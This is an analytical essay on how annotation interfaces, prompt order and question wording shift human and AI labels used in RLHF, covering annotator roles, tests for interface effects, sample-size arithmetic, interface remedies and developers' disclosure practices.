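Asking a model for its explanation first can by itself change its verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models assign blame in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Putting the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, which developers use for standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Repeating an unchanged prompt gave a different verdict in about 8% of cases. The test used equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, which overrepresented the contested kinds, so the rates would probably be lower on typical posts.

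When the researchers removed the fixed options and gave the models only the post, 55% of verdicts changed. Some of these changes may be classification errors, because another model turned the free-form advice into verdicts, and two human checkers agreed on only 66% of such cases. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in these tests.

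More recent models look steadier when only the wording changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on ten dilemmas, each worded in two equivalent ways. Every model gave the same verdict for both wordings on at least nine of the ten. Turning on the reasoning mode changed only 1% to 9% of verdicts across 100 scenarios. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a substantial wording effect, and Madur didn't vary the order of options or the layout. On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed, their agreement with reasoning off was close to chance, so for contested questions the choice of rater may matter more than the phrasing.

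### What a developer gains

AI raters make it cheap to test whether the interface matters. Labelling the 3,000 tweets three times under one design cost Reiter and colleagues between $0.18 and $0.83 with GPT-4o-mini, and between about $3 and $14 with GPT-5.4. A developer can also give every version to the same rater in separate calls, without the memory and fatigue that complicate repeated tests on people. However, developers may still choose a design because it costs less. Batching cut costs by about 76%, but it also changed offensive-language labels more than any other design change did.

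Extra AI votes add less information than votes from extra people, because ten runs of one model mostly repeat a single judgment, including any effect the prompt had on it. If an AI rater is highly repeatable and a new prompt changes its choice between two close replies, nearly all its votes switch. The training data then show a near-unanimous preference where people would have been almost evenly split.

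Comparing prompts also can't show which answer is right. If an AI rater marks 20% of tweets as hate speech under one prompt design and 35% under another, the developer still needs people, or a human-written policy, to decide between them. None of these studies trained a chatbot on labels from different prompts.

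## When is an interface effect an error, and how can it be measured or reduced?

If two versions of a screen lead to different labels, a developer can't call either set wrong without some idea of what the right label would be. That depends on why the developer is asking people in the first place. Coyne describes three roles that annotators might have:

- Extension. Annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every reply. The right label is the one the designers would have given, and they can overrule annotators whenever they disagree.
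- Evidence. Annotators help the developer find something out. It may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or it may be what a community finds offensive.
- Authority. Annotators decide. A representative group of the public settles how the chatbot should behave, and the designers have a reason to comply even if they would have decided differently.

Suppose a chatbot quotes a popular song that contains a slur, and 60% of annotators call the reply offensive. The developer then adds an example to the instructions in which company staff marked quoted lyrics as acceptable, and the share drops to 45%. If the annotators' job is extension, the example worked, and the error was in the earlier labels. If they are supplying evidence about what the community finds offensive, the new labels are worse, because the developer told them what to answer. If they have authority, the developer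 has interfered with a decision it had handed to them.

Other shifts are errors whatever the role. Suppose the share had dropped to 45% because the developer ticked "not offensive" in advance and hurried annotators left it ticked. That shift would be an error even if the designers, the community and a representative panel disagreed about song lyrics, because annotators who overlook a box aren't expressing a view on the lyrics.

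Coyne thinks the role should depend on the question. Designers can reasonably set a chatbot's tone themselves, since it is their product. Factual questions need evidence from people who know the subject, and questions about offensiveness need evidence about community standards. Coyne favours giving a representative group authority on political controversies. A developer would therefore need several sets of annotators with different instructions. That costs more, and somebody would still have to decide what to do when the results conflict.

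Quality checks also have to fit the annotators' role. When OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, it used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cutoff. This makes sense when annotators are meant to extend the researchers' judgment to more cases, and the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In a study of public values, the same cutoff would remove the people whose disagreement the developer was trying to measure.

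Vague instructions leave annotators to pick a role. If the screen only asks whether a reply is harmful, one annotator may apply company policy as she imagines it, another may give his own view, and a third may guess what most people would say. Coyne suspects this is partly why annotators often agree so little. A question like "Which best fits company policy?" makes the role much clearer.

### Is any interface neutral?

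The role determines whose judgment counts, but not the conditions in which people should make it. Some researchers doubt that neutral conditions exist. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, criticise AI developers for seeking a "view from nowhere", a judgment that doesn't depend on who makes it. They argue that whether a text seems fair depends partly on the reader's experience and social position, and that different parts of a person's background matter in different cases. Ghafouri and colleagues add that in many domains people may have no preference until somebody asks, in which case there is no undistorted answer to compare other answers with.

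Some interfaces are better than others, even though none is neutral. The same is true of courtroom procedures: a trial in which the jury hears both sides is better than one in which it hears only the prosecution. We don't need to know the right verdict to rank conditions of judgment in this way. An annotator is in a better position to judge if she has read both replies, understands the question and can give the answer she wants to give.

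One way to test whether an interface effect is an error is to tell annotators how the screen affected their answers and ask whether they still stand by them. An annotator who learns that she chose a reply because it was on the left will probably want to retract her answer, while one who changed her mind about a tweet after learning its dialect probably won't. The test is less useful in harder cases, since people who judged the footbridge case before the trolley switch may sincerely disagree about whether the comparison misled them or taught them something. The choice-blindness experiments also show how easily people defend an answer they never gave.

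### Changing the interface so that answers fit the algorithm

An algorithm that learns from people's choices needs an assumption about how they choose. Researchers usually try to make this assumption more realistic. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change how people choose to fit the assumption.

Their participants learned a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gets 50 points for reaching its destination. They then looked at pairs of short routes and said which they preferred. The researchers considered two ways of scoring a route:

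- partial return = the points the vehicle earned along the route
- regret = the points it gave up by not making the best available moves

A detour to collect a coin may earn more points within the few moves shown but have more regret because it leads away from the destination. An algorithm can assume that people choose between routes by points or by regret. In both cases, the probability of preferring one route is a logistic function of the difference between the two routes' scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

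In three separate interventions, the researchers displayed the relevant score beside each path, taught people to calculate it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage choices by partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage choices by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

| Intervention | People per group | Moved choices towards partial return | Moved choices towards regret |
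|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in the delivery game, then test in a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Training in partial return carried over to the new game, which had a spaceship and different point values, but training in regret didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning another game tired people. Regret training also had less room to change people's choices, because untrained people already chose much as the regret score predicts.

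Two other results suggest caution. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question written to promote a third way of scoring routes significantly moved people towards regret instead. In the original game, teaching people partial return made their choices fit the assumption much better, but the algorithm learned a worse set of point values from those choices. The groups were also small, and the significance tests seem to compare individual answers, up to 50 from each person, so one or two unusual participants could have influenced a result.

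Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not what they value. This is plausible in a game where the researchers supplied the values. Moral judgments have no agreed point system, so it is harder to tell whether an interface has changed people's values or only how they express them. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to confront a violent neighbour, and the confrontation happens to go well. Annotators might approve if asked about the outcome and disapprove if asked about the quality of the advice. Ethicists have long disagreed about whether luck should count, and a developer who picks the question that suits the algorithm takes a side in that dispute.

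One reasonable distinction is between helping people apply a standard they already accept and changing which standard they apply. Showing someone a total she would otherwise have to add up is help. Teaching her to ignore outcomes is steering, although under extension it may just be job training. If she has authority, it is closer to lobbying a legislator. Developers should also check whether the influence lasts, as it did for days in Treiman and colleagues' training experiments.

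### How to test for an interface effect

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, break a recorded label into parts:

recorded label = true label + item difficulty + annotator's tendency + passing noise

Item difficulty covers errors that an ambiguous item causes in everyone. The annotator's tendency is a stable habit, such as being strict, while passing noise comes from things like tiredness and distraction. A habit can be separated from noise only if the same person labels the same item more than once. Chew and colleagues also have a version of the model in which the true label can differ between people. That seems to fit many moral questions better, though they tested the model on a language task that wasn't about morality.

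The equation has no separate term for the interface. If a screen makes everybody slightly harsher, the harshness looks like part of the true label, so a developer has to vary the screen. A full test could go like this:

1. Decide which role the annotators have and how large a shift would matter.
2. Choose one set of items, including close calls, and randomly assign annotators to different versions of the screen. Give two groups the identical version, as a baseline for chance differences.
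3. Show each annotator a few items again after a delay, to measure ordinary inconsistency.
4. Counterbalance the order, so that each item comes early for some people and late for others and each reply appears equally often on the left. Look separately at the first item each person judged, since no earlier item could have affected it.
5. Ask the same question in wordings that should mean the same thing, such as whether a reply breaks a rule and whether it complies. Have other people check beforehand that the wordings really are equivalent.
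6. Collect ratings as well as choices, and offer "tie", "both are bad" and "don't know" in some versions.
7. Train several small reward models on each version's labels and compare how they score new replies. Test every model on labels from all the versions.

Survey researchers routinely do much of this. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a 2026 short course, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter recommend testing the instructions on a few annotators first, keeping definitions on the screen instead of behind a link, and recording how long annotators take and which answers they revise. Timing can help explain a shift in judgments. For example, annotators who accept a pre-filled label in two seconds probably haven't considered the reply.

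Repeating items can't reveal that an annotator always reads a word like "helpful" in an unintended way. To detect this, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they read the question and checking whether particular items work differently in different groups.

### How many annotators does a test need?

Suppose 50% of annotators call a reply harmful on the current screen, and the developer wants to know whether a new screen would raise this to 55%. The usual formula for comparing two separate groups is:

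people per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per version. A pilot with 100 people per version would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the same shift, so finding no significant difference in a small pilot is very weak evidence that there is no shift.

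The number of people needed to detect a shift depends on where it happens. Detecting a move from 90% to 95% takes about 430 people per version, while detecting a move from 48% to 52%, which reverses the majority, takes about 2,450.

This assumes one answer from each person. Annotators usually give many, and one person's answers are correlated. If each person gives 20 answers, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the developer needs 2.9 times as many answers (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 4,520 per version from 226 people. At 10 cents an answer, testing two versions would cost about $900.

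Showing both versions to the same people can also reduce the number of participants needed. If 15% of people switch from "not harmful" to "harmful" on the new screen and 10% switch the other way, about 780 people in total would be enough to detect the five-point difference. But some will remember their first answer and repeat it, which could hide the effect.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that running every check on every label would be too expensive, and suggest repeating a small subset of items. Developers could also run the larger tests only on questions where annotators are nearly evenly split.

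### Remedies that change the task

Long replies are hard to compare, and tired annotators may do whatever the layout makes easiest. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tested an interface that uses GPT-4 to break each reply into short claims. The screen lists the claims from both replies side by side, links similar ones and uses lighter grey for those that seem less relevant to the user's question. Annotators can still read the full replies, and they still give one overall verdict.

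In a study of DxHF, 160 people judged which of two replies was more helpful, five times on an ordinary screen and five times with DxHF. Their choices matched the labels in Anthropic's public dataset 61.6% of the time on the ordinary screen and 66.3% with DxHF. The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among people who were not completely certain of their answers. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. Over 100,000 comparisons, that adds 500 hours, or £6,000 at the study's rate of pay.

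This may be worthwhile. If three people each had an independent 61.6% chance of matching the label, their majority would match it about 67% of the time. DxHF therefore raised agreement with the labels nearly as much as two extra annotators per pair would have under ideal conditions. But a judgment that matches the label isn't necessarily right, because the labels are noisy and came from earlier workers using an ordinary screen. The study also used only ten pairs of replies.

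The method probably wouldn't work as well for moral judgments. Shi and colleagues tested only helpfulness, and they say the design doesn't suit judgments of tone or overall coherence. A reply that answers a question about a religion accurately but with obvious contempt could look harmless as a list of claims. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the model that chooses what to emphasise might introduce its own bias.

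Arzberger and colleagues instead asked annotators to think about themselves as well as the text. Thirty online workers rated the fairness of short texts, said which parts of their identity or background seemed relevant, highlighted the wording that had influenced them and explained their reasoning. Many slowed down and considered other people's perspectives, and the exercise prompted some to change their views. It also brought up uncomfortable emotions. The two rounds of labelling took 32 minutes on average and cost about £4.80 per worker.

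Such explanations could help a developer see why people disagree. But the study was qualitative and didn't measure whether the fairness ratings improved. Asking people about their identity while they judge may also make their identity matter more to the judgment, which would itself be an interface effect. Letting annotators discuss a case carries a similar risk.

### What developers leave undisclosed

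Outsiders can't check for interface effects if they don't know what annotators saw. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) compares RLHF to survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and to content moderation, because the results determine what a chatbot will and won't say.

D'Alonzo and colleagues find that RLHF falls short of survey standards in several ways, including whether the questions measure what developers think they measure and which population the raters are supposed to represent. Viewed as content moderation, RLHF is hard to scrutinise because the rules are embedded in the model. Chatbot users never see the replies that training made less likely, whereas people may notice when their post disappears from a social network. D'Alonzo and colleagues also read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation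 from 2017 onwards, and conclude that current disclosure is too limited for people with different values to evaluate the deployed systems.

OpenAI was fairly open about how it chose and instructed InstructGPT's annotators. Ouyang and colleagues reported testing whether candidates flagged the same sensitive text as the researchers, and asking them for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge such text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) quotes the public instruction sheet, which had annotators mark, among other things, whether a user was asking for a moral judgment.

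Eckman and colleagues call on AI researchers to release their instructions and screenshots of the interface, and to report how they selected annotators. Screenshots would show a missing tie button or a pre-ticked box, which written instructions might not mention. But later processing of the answers, such as Anthropic's removal of the weakest preferences, can't be seen in a screenshot, so a useful record would also include how the developer orders the items, which answers it discards and how it combines the rest.

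*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists, among the things companies should disclose, how they checked the quality of the feedback and how consistent the raters were. Developers may worry that disclosure helps competitors or people who want to misuse a model, but the paper argues that companies can often describe safety measures without revealing how to build them, and can show sensitive details privately to auditors.

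Disclosure would also make it easier to check what companies say about their annotators. Coyne warns that a company might present its chatbot as reflecting the judgment of experts or the public while its own staff keep control, for instance by choosing annotators who agree with them. The company would then seem less responsible for harmful replies than it is.
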